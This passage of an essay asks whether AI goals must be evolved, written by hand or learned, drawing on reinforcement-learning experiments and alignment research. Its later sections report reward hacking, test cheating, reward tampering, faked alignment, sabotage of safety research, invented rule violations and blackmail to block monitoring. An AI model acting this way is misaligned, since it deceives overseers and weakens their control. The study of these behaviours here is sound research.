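R is the reward just received, Q(now) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards. The method then adds part of the error, say half, to Q(now). Suppose all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot earns 1 point when it puts a cup in the cupboard. The error is 1, so the estimate for putting the cup in rises to 0.5. The next time the robot opens the cupboard, it earns nothing, but the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0 = 0.45. The estimate for opening the cupboard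 therefore rises to 0.225, and the robot comes to open the cupboard because it can then put the cup in.

Pretrained language models fail Butlin's test because their predictions during training do not affect the text they see next. He mentions that developers may tune such models by reinforcement learning, which matters greatly for Sutton's claim. Butlin excludes systems that learn only which of several options brings the most reward when the choice does not affect what comes next. A model that receives a score for each isolated answer somewhat resembles these systems, although each word it writes does affect the words that follow. A model that learns by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again meets the test much more clearly. By Butlin's standard, training of that kind can produce an agent, if only a minimal one.

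Patel also said that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give it that goal. He added that mathematics differs from the physical world because a system has to learn from experience how the physical world works. That may be true, but it concerns what the system knows, not whether it has a goal.

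In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton stressed that a language model's weights never change while people use it. An inability to learn during use is a serious weakness, especially in a home, where a system would need to learn one family's habits. But a chess program with fixed weights still tries to win, and it will find a new route if its opponent blocks the old one. Butlin also counts a trained system as an agent after its learning has stopped, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning.

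Sutton also follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and infers that a system without goals is not intelligent. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* discusses a similar definition and distinguishes achieving one's own goals from being able to achieve goals in general. A capable servant can achieve goals in general, whatever the servant's own wants are. A language model could therefore be intelligent by something close to McCarthy's definition even if all its goals came from its users.

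Butlin's test has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose engineers record everything a reinforcement-trained robot does and train a second network to copy it, one recorded action at a time. Like the original, the copy keeps the room tidy, and when somebody puts the cups back on the table, it fetches them again. Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because the copy's training did not depend on the results of its actions. As with Swampman, two systems that behave alike are classified differently because of their pasts. Yet the owner would be wise to treat both robots the same way.

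In another respect, Butlin's test may be too easy to pass. Abel and Ho describe how psychologists separate goals from habits by changing what an action leads to. If a rat stops going to the old place in a maze after experimenters move the water, that is evidence that the rat was pursuing the water. Suppose the owner now tells the robot to leave the cups on the table. A robot with only Q-learning's stored estimates would keep opening the cupboard until enough unrewarded attempts had lowered those estimates. A robot that had a model of what its actions lead to, and could revise what it counted as rewarding, would stop at once. Butlin regards both as agents, but only the second clearly acts for the sake of an outcome.

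Not everyone accepts that any of this amounts to agency. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, without asking how that is possible. Butlin does ask, and his answer supports the limited conclusion that training on reward can give a system a goal. It does not follow that the goal is to get reward, or that it is the goal the designers meant the reward to express. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares one kind of reinforcement learner to an agent with desires and a little demon that alters them. In this comparison, reward shapes what the agent desires but is not itself what the agent desires.

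The mathematics also doesn't show whose purpose a reward expresses, because the theorem applies to both an agent's preferences and its designer's. When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general learning system, Sutton replied that the reward function is arbitrary. It might be winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel, and he would add some reward for understanding the environment. A programmer wrote the chess player's reward, and evolution produced the squirrel's.

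## Whether rewards themselves have to be evolved

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, but squirrels look for food, warmth and somewhere safe to sleep, not for ways to leave copies. Squirrels that found these things rewarding left more descendants, so later squirrels inherited the tendency to find them rewarding. An animal's rewards are in this sense a stand-in for reproductive success. People who think machine motivation has to evolve infer that no other process could produce a good stand-in.

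Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give an argument that seems to support this. If an animal learns from experience, something in it has to evaluate the results of its actions. The animal might have learned to make that evaluation, but then another evaluation must have guided the learning, and so on without end. At least one "motivation system" must therefore be innate.

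The argument shows that an animal cannot learn all of its standards within its lifetime. But "innate" need only mean that the evaluation was in place before learning began, and an engineer can also supply one, as the programmer of a chess player does. The dispute is therefore about whether anything other than evolution can find an evaluation that works well, which researchers have studied experimentally.

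### A search for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated reward from *fitness*. Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, comparable to an animal's number of offspring, while reward is what the agent learns from at each step. For every candidate reward function, a computer simulated many lives of an agent that learned from that reward, and averaged their fitness. The best reward function is the r that maximises

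E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is that history's fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance events.

The agents used Q-learning and lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and a meal prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The computer tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

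| State | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalised thirst, although thirst did not directly reduce fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating got nothing for drinking until it had crossed the grid and eaten. With the thirst penalty, drinking immediately raised its reward from −0.05 to −0.01. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and some rewards that favoured drinking more strongly produced agents that drank so much they ate too little.

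The small negative rewards also encouraged exploration. If an agent's estimates all start near 0 and it gets a small negative reward on every hungry step, it soon rates the actions it has tried below those it hasn't. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else does not have this effect. Singh and colleagues think this is probably why such a reward did very badly, even though it corresponds most directly to fitness.

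Their second world had two boxes instead of food and water. A closed box normally contained food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards for this version penalized the agent 0.05 on most hungry steps but only 0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, which an observer might have called play. When the food appeared, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. An agent with the best reward based on fitness alone had to begin learning this at step 10,000. It also tended to wait beside one box, although running between the two would usually have brought it more food.

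In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a world in which rewarding fitness was worse than useless. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and can see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The best reward they found for each step was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

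where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after 2 steps earns 0.49, and repeating it after 20 steps earns 0.94, over six times as much as the 0.147 for a worm. In a life of 10,000 steps, a bird with this reward ate about 409 worms on average. A bird that acted at random ate about 61, and one whose reward was fitness itself ate about 1. This last bird planned its moves with a model of the world that kept predicting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck.

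The best reward differed from fitness in these experiments because the agents had limitations. Some had short lives, and the bird could neither see the worm nor remember which corridors it had just searched. According to Singh and colleagues, rewarding fitness alone would have been enough if an agent lived long enough, its world didn't change, and its learning method was sure to find the best policy. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best if its only aim were to have as many descendants as possible. Animals lack that understanding, so they do better if eating and sex are rewarding in themselves.

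If that is right, a machine might need fewer built-in rewards the more it already knows. The Q-learners started with no knowledge and had to discover that drinking makes eating possible, but a pretrained language model could read this in the task description. The thirst penalty would probably help a system much less if it could plan with that knowledge, though none of these experiments used such a system.

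The results also complicate the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that a reward should specify what a robot should achieve, not how. The reward that got the bird the most worms was mostly for looking around. Singh and colleagues still recommend the advice to anyone writing a reward by hand, because it is easy to reward a subgoal that the agent then pursues without ever reaching the goal. They found their own rewards through an extensive search, which they take as support for the view that evolution is essential to making reinforcement learning useful in animals.

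In the first two worlds, their search tried every reward function on a list, and in the bird's world it sampled more finely where that helped. This was not evolution, because there was no population of agents that inherited rewards from their parents. Barto (2010) reports another method, which uses calculus to estimate how a small change in an agent's reward function would affect its fitness, then adjusts the reward to increase fitness. Starting from random rewards, it found high-performing ones for the hungry-thirsty and boxes worlds. Other researchers have bred small programs that compute rewards for the hungry-thirsty world. Breeding, gradient methods and trying every option can therefore all find good rewards, at least in worlds of 36 squares.

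### Agents that inherit their standards

In those searches, the experimenters supplied the fitness measure. David Ackley and Michael Littman had earlier asked whether learning could work with no feedback except natural selection. In their *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), simulated creatures live among edible plants, predators, trees that offer shelter, and walls. Each creature inherits the starting weights of two small neural networks. An action network chooses its movements, and an evaluation network turns what it senses into a number for how good its situation is. If the number goes up after a move, the creature becomes more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances, and if the number goes down, less likely.

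The action network changes in this way throughout life, but the evaluation network stays fixed. A creature can therefore inherit a liking for being near plants and still have to learn how to reach them. If it inherits a liking for predators, it learns to approach them and probably dies without offspring. Selection thus acts on what the creatures like, without anyone specifying what is good for them.

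Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both learned and evolved with creatures that only learned, only evolved, kept fixed random networks, or moved at random. They report that more populations survived to the end of the simulation with learning and evolution together than with either alone. They gave no statistical tests and too little detail for others to repeat the experiment exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping each run after 2,000 steps or when every creature was dead.

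| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Creatures that both learned and evolved again did best, but they lasted only about 60 steps longer than those that only learned. The creatures that only learned did surprisingly well, since they inherited nothing and selection had not shaped their evaluation networks. Those that only evolved did worse than creatures moving at random, possibly because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time to work. Ackley and Littman followed one population for millions of steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules. Creatures that used these rules and only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than network creatures that learned and evolved. How a creature represented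 its choices therefore mattered more in this test than whether its standards had evolved. The work is a preprint, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used ChatGPT for the first drafts, but the code is public, so others can check the figures.

In the original long simulation, behaviour that creatures first had to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Ackley and Littman also described a related effect, which they called shielding. Once creatures were born with good habits, their evaluation networks could deteriorate without much harm, because the creatures acted well anyway. Evolution can thus leave a population that behaves well but evaluates situations poorly, which might do damage later if the world changed and the creatures had to learn again.

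Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made it too easy to evolve good standards, because their evaluation networks received direct readings of the creature's health and energy, which determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy used more abstract worlds in which no input stood out as a sign of fitness. In one of them, the situation is a string of four binary digits, and each of the four actions flips one digit. A string with two 1s is good, a string with three or four is bad, and the rest are neutral. An agent at 0111 should therefore flip one of its 1s, but it first has to evolve something that registers that two 1s are better than three.

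In some of these worlds, the agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning, while in others learning did not help. The evaluations that worked were systematically distorted, often in ways that helped by making important features of the world easier to learn. Like the thirst penalty, these distortions suggest that a good motivation system need not accurately represent what is good for the agent.

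### Innate drives and learned content in the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies a similar division to real brains. In his account, a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits built by the genome that make sugar pleasant and injury painful and produce at least the beginnings of social feelings. A much larger "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts life with learning rules but no useful content. It learns what the world contains and how to act in it, using rewards and other training signals from the steering subsystem.

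This arrangement leaves unclear how people come to care about particular friends, since a genome cannot specify who those friends will be or which brain cells will represent them. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict how the steering subsystem will respond. After enough pleasant evenings with a friend, just thinking about visiting her produces a prediction of pleasure. The steering subsystem can react to that prediction, so an innate drive becomes attached to a particular person.

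An experiment with rats makes this division plausible. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever appeared again, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new state. If they had relied on stored estimates of past reward, as basic Q-learning does, they would have stayed away. It looks as though the rats had learned that the lever meant salt, while an innate mechanism determined how much salt was worth to a body that lacked it.

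Researchers disagree about how much the genome can specify beyond such drives. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, more than 16,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot list them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genomes instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and that these rules account for most of what animals can do. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth.

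Byrnes can reply that the foal's walking depends largely on its brainstem and spinal cord, which he already counts as innate. Evidence that the cortex is adaptable also supports him. When Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, that part became able to process sight, though not as well as the usual area. But adaptability does not show that the cortex starts without useful structure. The size of the genome doesn't show this either, because 750 megabytes is ample for many drives and wiring rules. It does show that people must learn most of the particular things they care about.

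AI designers face a version of the genome's problem, because they write the reward before training has formed the concepts the reward should refer to. But unlike evolution, they can use a trained model that already distinguishes a friend from a stranger to supply the reward for another model. Byrnes worries more about what the reward should contain. He thinks nobody yet understands the innate circuits behind human kindness well enough to copy them, so designers might give a brain-like machine a steering subsystem without them.

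### Drives written by hand

Researchers already have formulas for some simpler drives. Curiosity is the easiest to compute. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the squared difference between the prediction and the observation. If the tidying robot predicts 2 spoons in a drawer and finds 5, its reward is (5 − 2)² = 9. The next time, it predicts 5 and gets no reward, so it moves on to another drawer.

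A well-known flaw of this formula is that a robot might watch television static forever, because static is never predictable. One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in prediction. If the error in the robot's predictions about a drawer falls from 9 to 4, it earns a reward of 5. Its error about the static hardly changes, so watching static earns almost no reward.

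*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. It is defined as the largest amount of information that the choice of action could carry about the later observation. If the result of each action is certain, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A robot in the middle of a room that can move in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and leave it where it is, so there are three different results and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. A robot rewarded for empowerment would tend to avoid corners and flat batteries without being instructed to.

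Neither drive depends on what the owner wants. A curious robot would get more reward from opening a private letter than from cleaning a worktop. Designers therefore usually combine such drives with a reward for the task, and the drives then serve much the same purpose as the bird's reward for looking around.

The third kind of drive imitates bodily need. In *homeostatic* reward, the agent monitors a quantity, such as its energy, that should stay near a set point. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked this out mathematically in 2014. In a simple version with one quantity and a set point of 100,

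drive = (100 − level)²

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. At level 60 the drive is 40² = 1,600. Ten units of food bring the level to 70 and the drive to 900, so the food earns 700. At level 90, the same food reduces the drive from 100 to 0 and earns only 100. At level 100 it overshoots, and the reward is −100. A fixed reward for food could not produce these differences, which resemble how much better a meal is when one is hungry.

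The formula also removes any incentive for an agent to starve itself to enjoy eating more. Falling from 90 to 60 raises the drive from 100 to 1,600, for a reward of −1,500. Climbing back earns 1,500, so the agent gains nothing. If later rewards count for a tenth less, climbing back is worth only 1,350 and the agent loses 150 overall. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield discuss a wider family of theories in which animals track both their current and their desired internal states. They see these theories as a response to two gaps in reinforcement learning as a model of animals: it doesn't explain where rewards come from or why the same thing is worth more in some circumstances than in others.

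Bodily need cannot be the only drive, however. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from needs such as hunger and pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with relieving them. Singh and colleagues review the findings that led most psychologists to abandon this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach it. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. If exploring were rewarding only because it had once led to food, animals should lose interest when it no longer did, but they don't. Babies also begin to explore too early to have learned any such link. Curiosity therefore seems to be a separate innate drive, and an engineer who copied only hunger and pain would leave it out.

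In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers should build robots with soft, sensor-filled bodies that could be damaged and would have to be kept within safe limits. Regulating such a body would give the robot a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour. Dreyfus thought machines would have to have needs of this kind before anything could matter to them. So far this is only a design proposal, and it does not depend on evolution, because engineers would choose both the body and its limits. The needs could still be the robot's own, though a critic may attribute them to the engineers, just as a newborn's hunger is the baby's own despite its outside origin.

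### Letting machines find the reward

Engineers have also begun to use language models to write rewards. In *Eureka*, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues described in 2023, GPT-4 takes the code of a simulated environment and a task description, and writes several reward functions as programs. The system trains a simulated robot on each one, returns the results to GPT-4 and prompts it to improve the best reward function. On 83% of 29 tasks, these rewards produced better performance than rewards written by human experts. This is a form of evolutionary search in which GPT-4 uses the task description and earlier results to write new variants, so far fewer of them are useless than with random mutation.

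Search can also produce the rule by which an agent learns from reward. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Satinder Singh and David Silver reported in *Nature* finding such a rule automatically. Many agents played in a variety of environments, and the system used gradients to adjust their shared learning rule so that they would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. But the rewards still came from the games' scores, so the search improved how the agents learned without changing what counted as success.

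*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) goes further by simulating agents whose reward functions change while they learn, without outside intervention. This suits a world in which nobody can fully specify the agents' goals in advance. The approach still faces the regress that Batali and Grundy described, because the designers must first supply the process that alters the rewards.

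Evolution is therefore not necessary for producing rewards that work. It produced the rewards of animals, but people have found good rewards for artificial agents using exhaustive search, gradients and language models, and have written usable drives by hand. Most of the evidence comes from small simulated worlds and robot tasks with a clear measure of success. It does not show that any of these methods could find rewards as good as those behind human friendship or conscience.

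The searches do not refute one part of the evolutionary view, because each needed a person to decide what counted as success, whether that was meals, worms or points in a game. A search scored by owners' ratings could settle on a reward that teaches household robots to hide breakages, just as retraining on highly rated visits could teach them to do so. Natural selection needs no human measure, but among self-copying robot programs it would favour whichever rewards made the programs good at copying themselves.

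## The view that goals can be learned without being written or evolved

Training can give a system a goal that nobody wrote and that did not evolve. A network that learns to imitate people may learn their aims along with their words. Reward may also strengthen a habit that happened to accompany the behavior the designers wanted.

### Imitating people who want things

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared language models to ghosts in his 2025 essay "Animals vs Ghosts" and again in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He told Patel that AI companies are not building animals because they are not running evolution, which built in abilities such as a newborn zebra's ability to run. Language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet, producing a purely digital thing that mimics humans. Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution",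 meaning a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in ability before reinforcement learning.

Patel objected that evolution mostly supplies a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since a network that predicts enough text also acquires general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. The objection seems stronger for motives than for knowledge. An animal inherits hunger through evolution and then learns what to eat. A network is pretrained on many descriptions of hungry people but does not become hungry, so any motive it gets from text has to start as a description.

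Karpathy's *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shape animals and language models. Natural selection gave animals strong drives for self-preservation, status, power and reproduction, and emotions such as fear and disgust. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating text. Reinforcement learning then adds what Karpathy calls an urge to guess the task and collect its reward. Companies also keep the versions that attract the most users, which he says produces a craving for the average user's approval. This selection by companies is breeding under the definitions used here. Karpathy uses "urge" and "craving" figuratively, and he offers no experiments to show that models have such states.

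Eric Drexler is more cautious about imitation as a source of motives. *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, describes a "mimicry channel". The training text is full of people who value staying alive, seek power and make long plans, and a model can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. Drexler contrasts them with an organism's drives, which organise everything it does. A robot trained on novels about resentful servants might act resentful when its owner's messages resembled those novels, but not otherwise. He thinks such patterns are easier to change than evolved drives.

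Marks and colleagues give examples of behaviour that seems to come from training text. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret, this shows what the model predicts an AI would hide, not that the model was hiding anything. Tice and others (2026) provide better evidence because they changed the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added descriptions of badly behaved AI and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved AI.

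### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022 about methods that adjust a network directly according to the reward its actions earn. In the simplest of these methods,

new weight = old weight + (step size × reward × slope)

where the slope is how fast the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action would rise if the weight rose. Suppose a single weight w determines whether the tidying robot puts a cup in the cupboard, with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 the probability is 0.5, and so is the slope. If the robot puts the cup away and earns 1 point, a step size of 1 raises w to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. With a reward of 0, nothing changes. The reward determines the size of the change, but the network never receives it as something to look at. The robot could therefore become very reliable with cups without having any state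 that represents reward.

Turner gives the example of a person who enjoys a pizza with friends. The pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "these friends are good company" and "the shop is close". It strengthens a desire for pleasure itself only if the person was already thinking about pleasure. Turner also argues that selecting systems that earn a lot of reward need not favour those that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the only red object in a maze is the one that earns reward, training favours reaching red objects too.

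The argument has critics. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who holds that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner's essay already grants this for an idealised agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward. Some people also see *reward hacking* as a counterexample. This is when a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

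Turner replied on his website, TurnTrout, that a model which cheats on a test is still producing something the test accepts. A system that wanted reward itself would interfere with the scoring, or choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment designed to lead a Claude model gradually toward changing its own reward function, he counts 8 such changes in 33,000 trials. The experiment tested only tampering, so it does not show whether a model might seek reward by legitimate means. Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, that a system would know nothing about reward until its other goals had formed, because a pretrained model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to doing the task.

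Part of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the outcome an agent acts to bring about from the measure that determines how its dispositions change. Reward is always a measure of this kind, but the agent may act to bring about something other than reward.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers whether a trained network could be an optimiser rather than only follow strengthened habits. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it keeps water in without searching for anything, though the person who designed it did search. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights.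 It might find weights that make the network search as well, and the network would then have its own standard that nobody wrote.

That standard could differ from the training objective without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network whose internal standard gives 1 point for reaching something red will score perfectly in training, but in a house with blue doors and red vases, it will go to the vases. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this gap, between the training objective and what the network pursues, from the gap between the training objective and what the designers want. The robot that hides clutter under the sofa is an example of the second gap, because it pursued what it was rewarded for, a clear view of the floor.

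Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which networks become optimisers were poorly understood, and they did not claim that networks usually do. A network can learn a goal without becoming an optimiser. If the robot's habits bring it back to the cups from any starting point, it has a goal in the sense used here, even if it never compares plans.

### The coin at the end of the level

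The first experiments to show this kind of failure used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right, next to a wall, in all 100,000 training levels. After 200 million training steps, the network could finish such levels competently.

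The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system in new circumstances competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. The reward was correct, but in training the character could earn it just as well by going right as by trying to get the coin.

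A goal of reaching the wall would also have fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. The character kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The network had thus learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall, and its behaviour followed only the first.

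The character often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun in which a network trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect only the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate near 60% is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned to pursue the coin.

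Two further games show other ways a network can learn the wrong goal. In one, the network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in its training made colour more important than shape. In the other, it earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests, the network still went out of its way to collect them all, although half of them were useless.

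Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how probable a system's movements would be if it were heading for a target with how probable they would be if it were only reacting to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, a simulated walker that kept returning to the target's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a route, and wandered at random when started elsewhere, had a probability of 0.0674. The method works when researchers can list the possible targets, which they can hardly ever do for a house.

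More varied training largely solved the problem. Putting the coin somewhere random in 2% of levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. But in both cases the designers knew which two things to separate. A household robot's training might contain hundreds of accidental pairings that nobody has thought of.

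These games give cleaner evidence that goals can be learned than any language model can. The networks had read no human text, so they could not have learned an evolved creature's desires from it, and nobody had written "go right" into them. However, the goals were very simple, and people had built the levels in which going right was rewarded.

### Narrow training that changes a whole character

Imitation and reinforcement act together in language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved as helpful assistants and trained them further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports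 that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions but only 6% of responses to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not produce it.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose a network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning. If a malicious assistant is five times as likely to supply unsafe code, each example multiplies the odds of malice by five. After three examples, those odds are 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. If the user asked for unsafe code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the odds would not change. A malicious character is also more likely to praise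 dictators, so the network's behavior changes well beyond coding. Training does not literally perform this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to treat training as pure updating on evidence.

Reward hacking can have the same effect. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and feign agreement with their training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main finding in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The instructions hinted at how to cheat, so the experiment did not test whether a model would discover this unaided.

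As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour elsewhere got worse. In one test, it worked as a trading assistant at a firm that would expand its AI trading if one more human manager were caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation to make that happen. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the firm from installing a system that would monitor it. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse. Models whose instructions described cheating as acceptable in that exercise mostly did not get worse either, although they cheated just as much. Jose and Stastny cite another group that found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the remedy may depend on the model or the tasks.

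Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same message beforehand by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A developer can evidently specify what a model will say about an act without controlling how doing it changes the model.

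Research on the networks' internal activity supports the idea of a shift in character. Nadaf had a model with 14 billion weights read the same responses twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in internal activity showed how the network represented the speaker. Blocking the resulting pattern during harmful training reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

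This comes close to showing that an internal state moves the model to act badly. But the result comes from one model, and blocking the pattern also prevented it from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught. In a separate comparison by Nadaf, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on teaching material 4.5 to 8.0%. At least at this scale, the apparent intent behind the code did not have the effect that Betley and colleagues found.

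Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of the bad character. They identified internal features that cause misalignment, searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Training on text about villains therefore seems to matter less than training to answer like a villain, which would make sense if training changes the assistant's character and not just what the network knows.

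*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage the network's ability to keep different characters apart. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and others, who argue that models learn "be bad in general" more easily than "be bad only in this subject". This fits well with the explanation from character, in which pretraining makes a generally bad character available and a small change may be enough to select it.

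### The comparison with human evolution

Human evolution is the best-known example of a process that selected for one thing and produced creatures that want another. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people want sex, company and sweet food, and many use contraception. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this comparison to argue that training an AI to behave well will produce an AI that wants something else, and that nobody will be able to predict what. Someone watching early humans would have seen sexual desire lead to children and would have had no reason to expect contraception.

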